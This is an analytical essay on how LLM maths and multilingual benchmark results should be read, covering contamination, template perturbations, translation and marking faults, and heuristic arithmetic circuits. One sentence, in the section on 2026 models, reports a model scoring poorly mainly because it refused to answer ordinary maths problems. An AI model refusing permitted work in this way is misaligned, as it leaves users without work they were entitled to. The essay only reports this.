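The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models also scored lower at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

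Only 14 people took the timed test, so GSM1k could still be slightly harder than GSM8K. But many weaker models also scored about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, which would be unlikely if the new problems were much harder. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets, though models that old solve so few of these problems that a difference would be hard to detect.

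Memorisation of test items explains only part of the losses. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test set tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was 0.36. One model with a large loss assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspected that training had exposed it to the right chains of reasoning but not to the problems themselves. They also stressed that a model with an inflated score can still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved over half of them.

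### Fifty versions of each problem

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 instances of each, making 50 test sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, some of which appear in the table.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Same, with two more conditions | Same, with an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
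| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned for chat | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

GSM-Symbolic hypothesises that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. The results with new names and numbers are weak evidence of this for the stronger models, since GPT-4o's score hardly changed and o1-mini's rose. Adding conditions makes a problem harder for anyone, so the lower scores on those problems don't point to a shortcut either.

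The irrelevant statements are better evidence. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Turning every number into an operation is a shortcut that works on GSM8K, where nearly every number matters. A few of the added statements are less clearly irrelevant, though. One problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" several of each, and a careful reader might reasonably wonder whether to exclude the donated items.

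Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it worrying that scores varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. But a model that is right 79.1% of the time should vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) = 4.1 points

The reported standard deviation was 3.0. This variation shows that success depended on the particular names and numbers, but it is no larger than expected for a model with this accuracy.

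A more informative measure is how unusual each model's score on the original problems is among its scores on the 50 new sets. Gemma 2 9B's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the new sets, GPT-4o mini's is 1.6 above, and GPT-4o's is almost equal to its average. In their own significance test, Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact, but they accept that the drops are not significant under a test that treats both scores as samples.

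Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight of the 20 models changed significantly, and chance alone would produce about one such result. They also found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this for each problem with

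γ = Σ log₁₀(n), summed over the whole numbers written as digits

For the original duck problem, γ is log₁₀ 16 + log₁₀ 2, or 1.5. With 143 eggs at $17 each, it is 3.4. With γ taken into account, four of the eight drops were no longer significant.

Długosz and colleagues then asked the models to write a short Python program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect, and Phi-2's drop was no longer significant, so the model's main weakness was probably arithmetic. The size of the numbers hardly affected Gemma 2 9B, and its drop was significant only with the standard GSM8K prompt, which they took as a sign of patterns learned from training data. Llama 3 8B often returned an empty answer when they changed the format of the worked examples.

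A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since 100 templates are too few to detect a small drop. All 20 models also had fewer than 30 billion parameters and dated from 2024 or earlier.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Neither N nor M is above seven, so arithmetic should not matter.

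GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another, over 60 attempts at each. Across four pairs, GPT-4o averaged 59% correct, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other 2024 models were below 40%.

As a control, the researchers kept the first sentence and the numbers but asked easier questions, such as how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1 and so requires the same sum. The models did well on these questions with every pair of numbers. This rules out arithmetic and trouble reading the numbers as causes of the original failures, which leaves the step of seeing the family from the brother's side.

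Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their small set of number pairs is a weakness. A wrong rule can also give the right answer by chance. If Alice has four brothers and three sisters, a model that repeats the number of brothers will correctly say "four". The researchers found right answers with wrong reasoning among the weaker models and corrected for them by hand.

They published the puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the next month, solved it almost every time but did badly on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. A month is little time for a puzzle to get into training data, but they showed that a leak could produce this pattern. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on instances of the original puzzle, its accuracy on most of them rose from near zero to near 100%, but it still did badly on the version with Alice and Bob.

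Models that reason at length before answering did better, but not all of them did well. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.8% and o1-mini 52.9%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning scored 0.3%, despite getting 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged over 70% on this and two harder versions, and changing the numbers in the problem affected their scores only slightly. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these two models had been trained on similar puzzles.

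### New numbers in nine languages

Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, combined templates with a change of language. From MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems available in many languages, they turned 225 problems into templates in English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. They generated five instances of each template and replaced the English names with local ones. The table gives average accuracy over the nine languages for five of their 12 models.

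| Model | Original | New names | New numbers | New names and numbers, irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.2 | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 76.6 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 66.3 | 64.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.5 | 79.4 | 74.1 | 71.4 |

Changing the names in a problem lowers scores by at most one point, while changing the numbers lowers them by 5 to 14. On the hardest version, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from first place to fourth, though only 0.6 points separate second place from fourth. The clearer change is at the top, where Claude Sonnet 4 went from 1.4 points behind Gemini to 3.6 points ahead.

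Testing Gemini 2.5 Flash only on the original problems in all nine languages would not have revealed this weakness, because the new numbers lowered its score by about the same proportion in each language. It kept 83% of its score in English (from 97.3 to 80.7), 84% in Twi (from 66.2 to 55.7), and between 82% and 88% in the other seven languages.

The similar loss across languages is a little surprising if the model had memorised the original answers. Answers memorised in English often fail to carry over to other languages, so changing the numbers should have lowered its score most in English. Harder arithmetic or a scoring fault would affect all languages alike. However, the models were prompted to reason in English, which might have helped them recall English answers to questions in Twi.

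Another reason to suspect that the new items in MGSM-Pro are harder is that GPT-4.1 lost 14.1 points on the English part of the test, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, lost only 0.1 on GSM-Symbolic. Both tests put new numbers into GSM8K problems. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, scored 90.0% on the same English items, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4.1. One would expect this gap if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder, but Xu and colleagues report no control for item difficulty.

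Some of the Japanese items are probably faulty. When only the names changed, 11 of the 12 models lost between 4.6 and 6.1 points in Japanese, and the loss was less uniform in every other language. Models with such different training are unlikely to have memorised the same share of the Japanese originals.

### Telling the explanations apart

Automatic rewriting makes faulty items more likely. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B find the formula behind each problem, choose new numbers and edit the text, and a program calculated the new answer. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. In the new version, she sells 30 and then a fifth as many, for a total of 30 + 30/5 = 36.

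The rewritten problems were all ones that GPT-OSS 120B had solved in their original form. On the new GSM8K versions, it scored 87.8%, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.6% and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 74.2%. On MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of shorter problems, all three models scored between 97% and 100%.

Barker and colleagues measured each drop on GSM8K from 100%, which gives 12 points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma 4. This overstates the loss for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 4, which had not solved all the originals. DeepSeek-R1 had solved 1,659 of the 2,000 original problems, so it can have solved at most 88% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. The limit for Gemma 4 is 86%. Measured from these limits, the drops are about 7 and 12 points, though the 732 problems that survived the checks may have been easier than the rest. GPT-OSS may also have solved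 some of the originals by luck, so it might not score 100% on a second attempt at them.

The pipeline produced an acceptable new version for only 39% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 94% and 96% for the other two sets. Undetected faults are therefore most likely in the set where the models did worst. Barker and colleagues also warn that long answers were sometimes cut off or unreadable to the scoring program, which may be why DeepSeek-R1 got only 83% on the original GSM8K problems. By comparison, Nezhurina and colleagues list a 70-billion-parameter model of the R1 family at 94.5% on much harder competition problems.

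A lower score on new versions has at least four possible causes, and each calls for a different control.

| Cause | What one would expect to see | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised originals | No loss in models that never saw the originals | Give both versions to such a model |
| Harder arithmetic | Larger losses with larger numbers | Match the numbers in size, or let the model run code |
| Answer-format faults | Correct working, but a missing or rejected answer | Read the failures, and count refusals and cut-off answers separately |
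| Faulty new items | Strong models and people fail the same items | Have people solve both versions |

The first control would show how much of a loss comes from memorisation, but it needs an equally able model that never saw the originals, and GSM8K has been public for so long that such a model is hard to find. Matching the difficulty of the items, as Zhang and colleagues did, is more practical. With matched items, one can also estimate how much a model would have to have memorised. If it recalls a share m of the original answers and solves the other problems as well as it solves new ones, then

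m = (original score − new score) / (100 − new score)

For Gemma 2 9B on GSM-Symbolic, m is 7.9 / 20.9, or 38%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the English part of MGSM-Pro, m is 16.6 / 19.3, or 86%. Harder arithmetic could account for much of Gemini's loss without any memorisation, though it's possible that the model memorised 86% of such a public benchmark.

### The models of 2026

In 2024, new names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic already had no effect on GPT-4o and o1-mini, and the strongest models have since become much less sensitive to other changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the form of AIME problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while open models lost far more. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer, so its score alone would make its reasoning look worse than it was.

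Irrelevant information also harms performance less than it once did. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on gradually altered versions of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. GPT-4o mini was the only model tested whose performance collapsed when the problems contained distracting context. Questions with an impossible premise, which a model should decline to answer, still caused sharp failures.

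Some recent papers still report the effect. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which also changes what GSM8K problems are about, reports measurable drops across 14 model settings. The drops were largest when it combined these changes with those of earlier tests such as GSM-Symbolic. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, still lists sensitivity to the choice of numbers among the four main ways models fail at basic arithmetic, even though leading models now score above 95% on GSM8K.

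Harder arithmetic may no longer be the main reason newer models make errors on new versions of familiar problems. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was no more robust on GSM-Symbolic when it could run code than when it reasoned in words. If arithmetic had caused most of its errors, running code should have helped. But GSM-Symbolic was public before the model's training ended, so the model may have seen these versions in training too.

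No published test appears to compare how the models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, perform on original and altered problems. The nearest evidence comes from *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of 100 questions written for a workshop. In the first round of testing, 41 of the questions were not solved by any model. In September 2026, four months after the workshop, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 of the 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85. The models are unlikely to have reached these scores by recalling an older benchmark, though the questions themselves could have leaked in the meantime. Because the questions have no familiar originals, the scores don't show whether these models would do better on problems they had seen before.

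## Gaps between languages that shortcuts do not explain

GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French on MGSM, the set of 250 GSM8K problems that professional translators put into ten other languages. Most of the gap came from faults in the test and in the program that marked the answers. GPT-5 could solve nearly all of the French problems, so the gap is not evidence that it had learned to solve English problems without learning maths.

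### Mistranslated questions and misread answers

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on MGSM in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* and found the results suspicious. Every model did worse in French than in English, and several did worse in French than in Swahili or Telugu, although they must have trained on far more French.

Some of the translations were wrong. In one English problem, every second glass costs 60% of the full price, but the German version applies that price to every additional glass. In another, the English question is how many girls are not in the girl scouts, while the German question is how many are. A model that answers these German questions correctly is marked wrong.

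The marking program deleted commas, which separate thousands in English but mark the decimal point in French, so it would turn "18,50" into 1850. It also failed to match Bengali numerals to the ordinary digits in the answer key. The table shows the effect of fixing the marking, the items, or both.

| Model and language | Original test | New marking | Corrected items | Both | English, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
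| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, Japanese | 91.2 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 99.6 |

The new marking reduced GPT-5's gap in French from 17.6 points to 7.6, and correcting the items as well reduced it to 1.2 points, or three questions out of 250. Gemma's very low score in Bengali was almost entirely due to a marking error.

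The corrections may also have removed some real gaps. Peter and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate the questions that most of the strong models got wrong, then repeated the translation or reworded the questions until models could solve them. The girl scouts question needed this. But a correct Telugu sentence that the models had misunderstood would also have been reworded until Gemini produced an easier version. The procedure also misses errors that don't change the answers. One German problem has "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", and most models inferred the intended day. Translators could avoid both problems by checking a random sample of items without knowing which ones the models had failed. The gains from better marking don't depend on the translation corrections.

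MGSM can no longer separate the best models. Vals AI's *MGSM* (2026), a page of test results, gives a top score of 95.2% as of January 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. In Peter and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 93.8% over all 11 languages on the original test and 99.2% after both corrections. A model therefore probably can't score much above 95% on the original without reproducing the test's mistakes. Vals AI still suggests that lower scores outside English come from an imbalance in training data, but this explanation seems mostly wrong for the strongest models. MGSM-Pro takes its templates from MGSM, so any mistranslation its makers missed will be in every new version of the problem.

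Machine translation causes similar errors. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied five English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. In the French version of a question about morality, "wrong" became "faux", which means factually incorrect. In Danish, a question about a car's stopping distance became one about stopping time.

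The researchers had four language models mark the translation errors, then estimated the effect of an error on accuracy, controlling for whether the tested model had solved the English original and for faults in that original. An error was associated with a loss of about 6 to 8 points. The markings are rough, since even the best of the four models, GPT-5.2, often disagreed with professional translators about where the errors were. But the estimates were similar whichever model marked the errors.

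The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how many items have errors. If 30% of items have errors and accuracy on those items is 7 points lower as a result, the total score falls by about 2 points (0.3 × 7). Thellmann and colleagues also found that the errors changed models' scores much more than their ranking. A flawed Danish test can therefore still show which of two models is better in Danish, while exaggerating how much worse both are than in English. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) points out that translation can also raise a score, for example when the ending of a gendered adjective gives away the right option.

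### Too little training in the language

After both corrections to MGSM, GPT-OSS 20B still scored 18 points lower in Swahili than in English. GPT-5 scored 98.4% on the same Swahili items, so neither the items nor the marking can be the main cause. GPT-OSS 20B is a small model that was probably trained on little Swahili. It could solve these problems in English, so its difficulty must have been with the Swahili text. Such difficulty can lower a score without any shortcut, as it would for a person who reads Swahili badly.

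More training in a language may not be enough to close the gap. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) reports that understanding the question remained a main bottleneck for models trained to reason in a language other than English, even with matched amounts of training.

High scores in other languages can also be a misleading measure of language skill. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) compares how models rank on multilingual tests and on English tests of the same skill. The rank correlation was 0.94 for competition maths and 0.83 for factual knowledge. The reported p-values are consistent with a comparison of only six models, so these figures are imprecise. But they suggest that the model that scores best on a multilingual maths test is usually the one that is best at maths. To measure a gap between languages,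 researchers need to compare the same model's scores in each language.

### Puzzles of adjustable difficulty

MGSM's problems take only a few steps, and Peter and colleagues warned that harder tests might still show large gaps. Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026), in *XLGoBench*, built a test that they could make as hard as they liked. It has five kinds of puzzle:

- Merchant: a merchant makes a long series of deals, listed out of order, and each one multiplies his wealth and adds to it. How much does he end up with?
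- Rooms: each key leads from one room to another. Given the first room and a series of keys, which room is the last?
- Rooms with chance: each key leads to one of two rooms, with stated probabilities. Which eight rooms are the most likely to be the last?
- Friends: given a list of friendships, what is the shortest chain of friends between two people?
- Tournament: given the results of matches, how do the players rank?

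A program generates each puzzle from about five sentence templates, and native speakers checked the templates in every language. Codes such as A1234 take the place of names, and the models give their answers in a fixed format, which avoids marking errors like those in MGSM. The languages are English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Tamil and Telugu. Jain and colleagues tested four models at 20 levels of complexity, with 50 puzzles at each level:

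4 models × 5 kinds of puzzle × 7 languages × 20 levels × 50 puzzles = 140,000 prompts

Accuracy was near 100% in every language on the simplest puzzles and about zero on the most complex. As complexity increased, accuracy often fell sooner in the other languages than in English, so the gaps appeared only at moderate complexity.

To summarise each pair of curves in one number, they used the signed maximum divergence (SMD):

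SMD = English accuracy at c* − accuracy in the other language at c*

where c* is the level of complexity at which the two curves are furthest apart. Here is an invented example:

| Complexity | English | Other language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 98 | 1 |
| 300 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| 500 | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| 700 | 20 | 22 | −2 |

The largest difference is at 500, so the SMD is 35. The average difference is only 13.5. A negative SMD means that the model did better in the other language at the point where the curves are furthest apart.

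The real values come from smooth curves that Jain and colleagues fitted to the results. Gemini 3 Flash solved an estimated 85.6% of the 667-room puzzles in English and 32.1% in Hindi, which gives an SMD of 53.5. The SMD measures the gap at its largest. Averaged over the whole range of complexity, the model scored 52.9% in English and 29.6% in Hindi, a gap of 23 points.

Each model has 30 SMD values, one for each kind of puzzle in each of the six other languages. The next table shows how many of these are statistically significant by the paper's test, along with each model's largest gap.

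| Model | Significant gaps out of 30 | Largest gap | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | Rooms, Hindi | 85.6 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | Merchant, Arabic | 88.0 | 26.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | Rooms, Tamil | 75.8 | 31.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11 | Merchant, Arabic | 59.6 | 38.6 |

Chance alone would produce about 6 significant gaps in 120, or perhaps a few more because the SMD picks out the largest difference. The models had 59, and in 58 of them the model did better in English. The exception was GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which did much better on the friends puzzle in Chinese than in English (70.6% against 45.1%).

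### Why the gaps appear in the middle

A small difference in error rates can produce this pattern. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps in English and 0.2% in Hindi, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. Its accuracy after n steps is then 0.999ⁿ in English and 0.998ⁿ in Hindi.

| Steps | English | Hindi | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 1.0 |
| 700 | 49.6 | 24.6 | 25.0 |
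| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

A test of ten-step problems would barely show the difference, which may be why the strongest models have almost no gap on MGSM. In this simple model, doubling the error rate never produces a gap of more than 25 points. The 53.5-point gap in Hindi would require the error rate to more than double, though the paper's curves differ somewhat in shape from the simple model's.

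### What the puzzle gaps can mean

The models can't have memorised the answers, because the program generated the puzzles for the experiment. Mistranslation is also unlikely, because the models solved the simple puzzles in every language, and those use the same templates as the hard ones. For two models, Jain and colleagues also translated the templates from the worst-performing languages back into English and found no significant change in accuracy.

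A shortcut tied to English wording is also unlikely to explain the gaps, because it should fail on the simple puzzles too. The gaps look more like the result of a method that works in every language but makes more mistakes in some.

The experiment doesn't show why the models make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Their training data may have contained similar puzzles mostly in English. Text in some languages also takes up more tokens, so the same puzzle makes a longer prompt. Most of the models reasoned in English while quoting from the original prompt, and may have made mistakes when switching between the two languages. Longer reasoning did not consistently go with smaller gaps between languages.

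Part of the gap may come from the design. Jain and colleagues kept the rules and formatting instructions in English in every version to avoid testing whether models follow instructions in other languages, so only the English puzzles were entirely in one language. They cite evidence that strong models handle mixed prompts well, but in Han and colleagues' tests, larger models tended to lose some accuracy when languages were mixed. Repeating the experiment with everything in Hindi would help show whether mixing languages contributed to the gap.

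Equal scores on these puzzles would not show that a model is equally good in both languages, because the puzzles require very little vocabulary and no cultural knowledge.

### Questions written by native speakers

For *MultiNRC*, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025) had native speakers write 1,055 questions in French, Spanish and Chinese. One asks for the dates of a trip to Cancún that includes the Día de la Candelaria and two full weekends, so answering it requires knowing that the holiday falls on 2 February. Another requires recognising that "marre tôt" sounds like "marteau" (hammer).

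The best model scored 49.0% on *MultiNRC* in 2025, and the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard for the benchmark had reached 65.2% by June 2026. These scores are low partly because Fabbri and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five leading models got it wrong. Comparing 65% here with 95% on MGSM therefore does not show how differently models handle native and translated questions.

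Asking the same questions in English is more informative. The annotators produced English versions of the cultural questions and the maths problems, which also need some local knowledge. The table shows the average change in score for 14 models when they answered in English.

| Type of question | From French | From Spanish | From Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture and tradition | −5.0 | +3.5 | +1.4 |
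| Maths with cultural content | +1.0 | +19.1 | +12.5 |

Fabbri and colleagues think models recall the facts needed for the maths problems more reliably in English. They suggest that the cultural questions need more obscure facts, which the models often haven't learned in any language.

The way the questions were selected could also produce gains. Models had to fail the questions in the original language but not in English, so scores should rise somewhat with any change of wording. But if this were the main cause, the five models used in the selection should have gained the most. On the Spanish maths problems, those models (or close versions of them) gained an average of 18.1 points, and the other nine gained 19.7. Scores on the cultural questions, which were selected in the same way, rose little or not at all. The English versions may also have been clearer, since the annotators aimed to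 translate the logic of a question rather than its exact words.

Scores on separately written tests are much harder to compare. The 14 models averaged 36.9% on the Chinese cultural questions and 26.2% on the Spanish ones, but the Spanish questions may simply be harder. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) makes this point about local versions of MMLU, where equal scores in two languages don't imply equal performance because nobody has matched the questions for difficulty. Even the same grammar task can differ in difficulty between languages. Matching a verb to its subject is trivial in Chinese, where the verb never changes, but hard in Georgian. According to the paper, well-translated maths problems are easier to compare.

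Researchers often have to choose between questions that are comparable across languages and questions that suit each language. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and counted every pairing of a dataset with a language. The content was translated from English in 56% of the pairings and originally written in the language in 36%. Languages with few resources typically had tests for only one to three kinds of task, so a researcher who finds a gap in such a language may have no second test to check it against.

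### Official translations in 43 languages

The international PISA tests for 15-year-olds are translated and checked unusually carefully because governments use them to compare school systems. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) uses 25 published multiple-choice PISA questions, 11 in maths and 14 in reading, in 43 languages. Sapenov and Savelka asked each question five times at each of several levels of reasoning effort.

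At the highest level, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 96.6% and GPT-5.1 averaged 95.7%. Claude's scores ranged from 88.0% in Greek to 100% in several languages, including English. GPT-5.1's ranged from 90.4% to 100%, and it did better in German (100%) than in English (96.8%). Scores were no lower on questions translated by Google Translate (97.4% and 96.1%), so good machine translation can be adequate for questions like these.

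This is good evidence that strong models have no large gaps on ordinary school questions, even in languages such as Basque and Kazakh. It is weak evidence about small gaps, because each question is worth 4 points and Claude's low score in Greek comes down to three questions. The questions were also public and mostly easy for these models. Both models scored fairly low in Greek, Icelandic, Italian and Korean, which may be due to a few awkward translations. PISA's records of how students did on the same questions could help check this.

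### What to check before inferring a shortcut

A researcher who finds a gap between two languages should first rule out the simpler causes:

1. **Marking.** Read a sample of the answers that the program marked wrong, looking for unfamiliar numerals, decimal commas and answers that it cut off or missed.
2. **Translation.** Have bilingual speakers check the items that the model solved only in English, along with a random sample of the others. If a different model solves the same items in the other language, they are probably sound.
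3. **Content.** Compare versions of the same questions, not separate exams, and look at questions that need local knowledge separately.
4. **Chance.** Count how many questions the gap represents, and repeat the test.
5. **Understanding of the language.** Ask the model to translate the questions it got wrong. If its translations are wrong, it misunderstood the questions.

GPT-5's gap in French would not have got past the first two checks.

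A gap that passes all five could still come from something other than a shortcut, such as a slightly higher rate of errors at each step. The researcher also needs to identify a specific rule the model might be using and work out which items that rule gets right in each language. The word-overlap rule, for example, fails on entailed items whose two sentences share fewer words after translation. If the extra errors are no more common on items where the rule stopped working than on the rest, that rule does not explain the gap.

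## One general ability or many heuristics

A model that does well in many subjects, formats and languages could still be using thousands of narrow rules that together cover the tests. Such a set of rules would affect the argument from many tests in the same way as a shared shortcut. The best evidence that models work this way comes from simple arithmetic, where researchers can study individual neurons.

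### How a model subtracts 68 from 226

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the components that four open models use to answer problems such as "226 − 68 =". They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, on problems it answered correctly. They used activation patching, which replaces a component's activity during one problem with its activity during another, such as "21 + 17 =". If this makes the right answer (158) less likely or the other problem's answer (38) more likely, the component matters to the calculation.

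Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to produce the answers to arithmetic problems. One neuron activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to even numbers, remainders or digit patterns. The researchers called this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics", and an automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule.

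None of these rules can solve the problem alone, but a few can do it together, as in this invented set:

| Rule | Answers that fit all the rules so far |
|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| It leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 10 | 158, 168, 178 |
| It leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 | 158 |

Each neuron applies a rule that slightly raises the scores of certain answers. The model then gives the answer with the highest total score, rather than eliminating answers one by one.

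To check that the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons assigned to one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and fell more on problems to which the rule applied. For each problem, they then switched off neurons for several of the rules that applied to it. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia 6.9B, another of the models, switching off 25 neurons per layer for the applicable rules reduced accuracy almost to zero.

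Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. The removals show that these neurons carry the answer, but not how the model computes it. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 depends on a rough estimate of the answer, so some of the subtraction must already have been done. A model that subtracted digit by digit would also need neurons to turn its result into an output, and removing those would do similar damage.

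*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that some heuristic neurons are fragments of digit-by-digit processing. A neuron that responds to answers with a remainder of 4 after division by 5 may be detecting a last digit of 4 or 9, and one that responds to answers in a range may be detecting the first digits. The evidence is a small qualitative study, so this is still a hypothesis.

Llama's mistakes also do not seem to come from missing heuristics. When it got a problem wrong, more heuristic neurons applied on average than when it got one right, but they added slightly less to the score of the right answer.

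### Whether a set of rules differs from an ability

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a rule that relies on simple cues and is not correct for every input. By this definition, every rule in the table is a heuristic. But together, rules of these three types give a unique answer whenever the range contains no more than 70 numbers, because two different numbers with the same remainders after division by 10 and by 7 are at least 70 apart. A set of heuristics can therefore form a correct method. The paper also warns that its analyses do not uniquely identify the mechanism a model uses.

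Arithmetic rules like these rely on facts about numbers, so they are not shortcuts. A model whose rules cover all numbers below 1,000 can do arithmetic in that range. In practice, its rules differ from a more general ability in how well the model does outside that range.

Ordinary tests can easily miss that difference. Suppose a model has 100 rules for a subject, and each independently solves 5% of the items. The share of items that no rule solves is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, which is about one question in a 200-question test. If each rule solves only 1% of the items in a neighbouring subject, the unsolved share rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A few dozen questions from the neighbouring subject would therefore reveal the problem, while more questions from the first would hardly help.

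Changing the form of a problem is a weaker test than it seems, because a model could solve several forms with one set of rules. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A core of the important neurons was the same in all three forms. Removing these shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

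Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that Llama 3 8B got right as code or as a word problem but wrong in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. They concluded that the failures came from the state of a shared mechanism, not from separate mechanisms for each form. But in the successful attempt, the layers containing these neurons already held the answer, so the experiment may have just copied that answer into the failed attempt. The original mistake could have happened earlier, for example in reading the problem.

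Larger numbers would be a better test of whether the rules amount to a general method. Llama 3 treats every whole number up to 999 as a single token, and both teams used only numbers in that range. They also had the models answer immediately. A model that reasons in writing can work through a subtraction column by column, so these results may not apply to how the models of late 2026 do arithmetic.

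### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which seems to suggest a single general ability. Psychologists have debated the same inference about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain the pattern.

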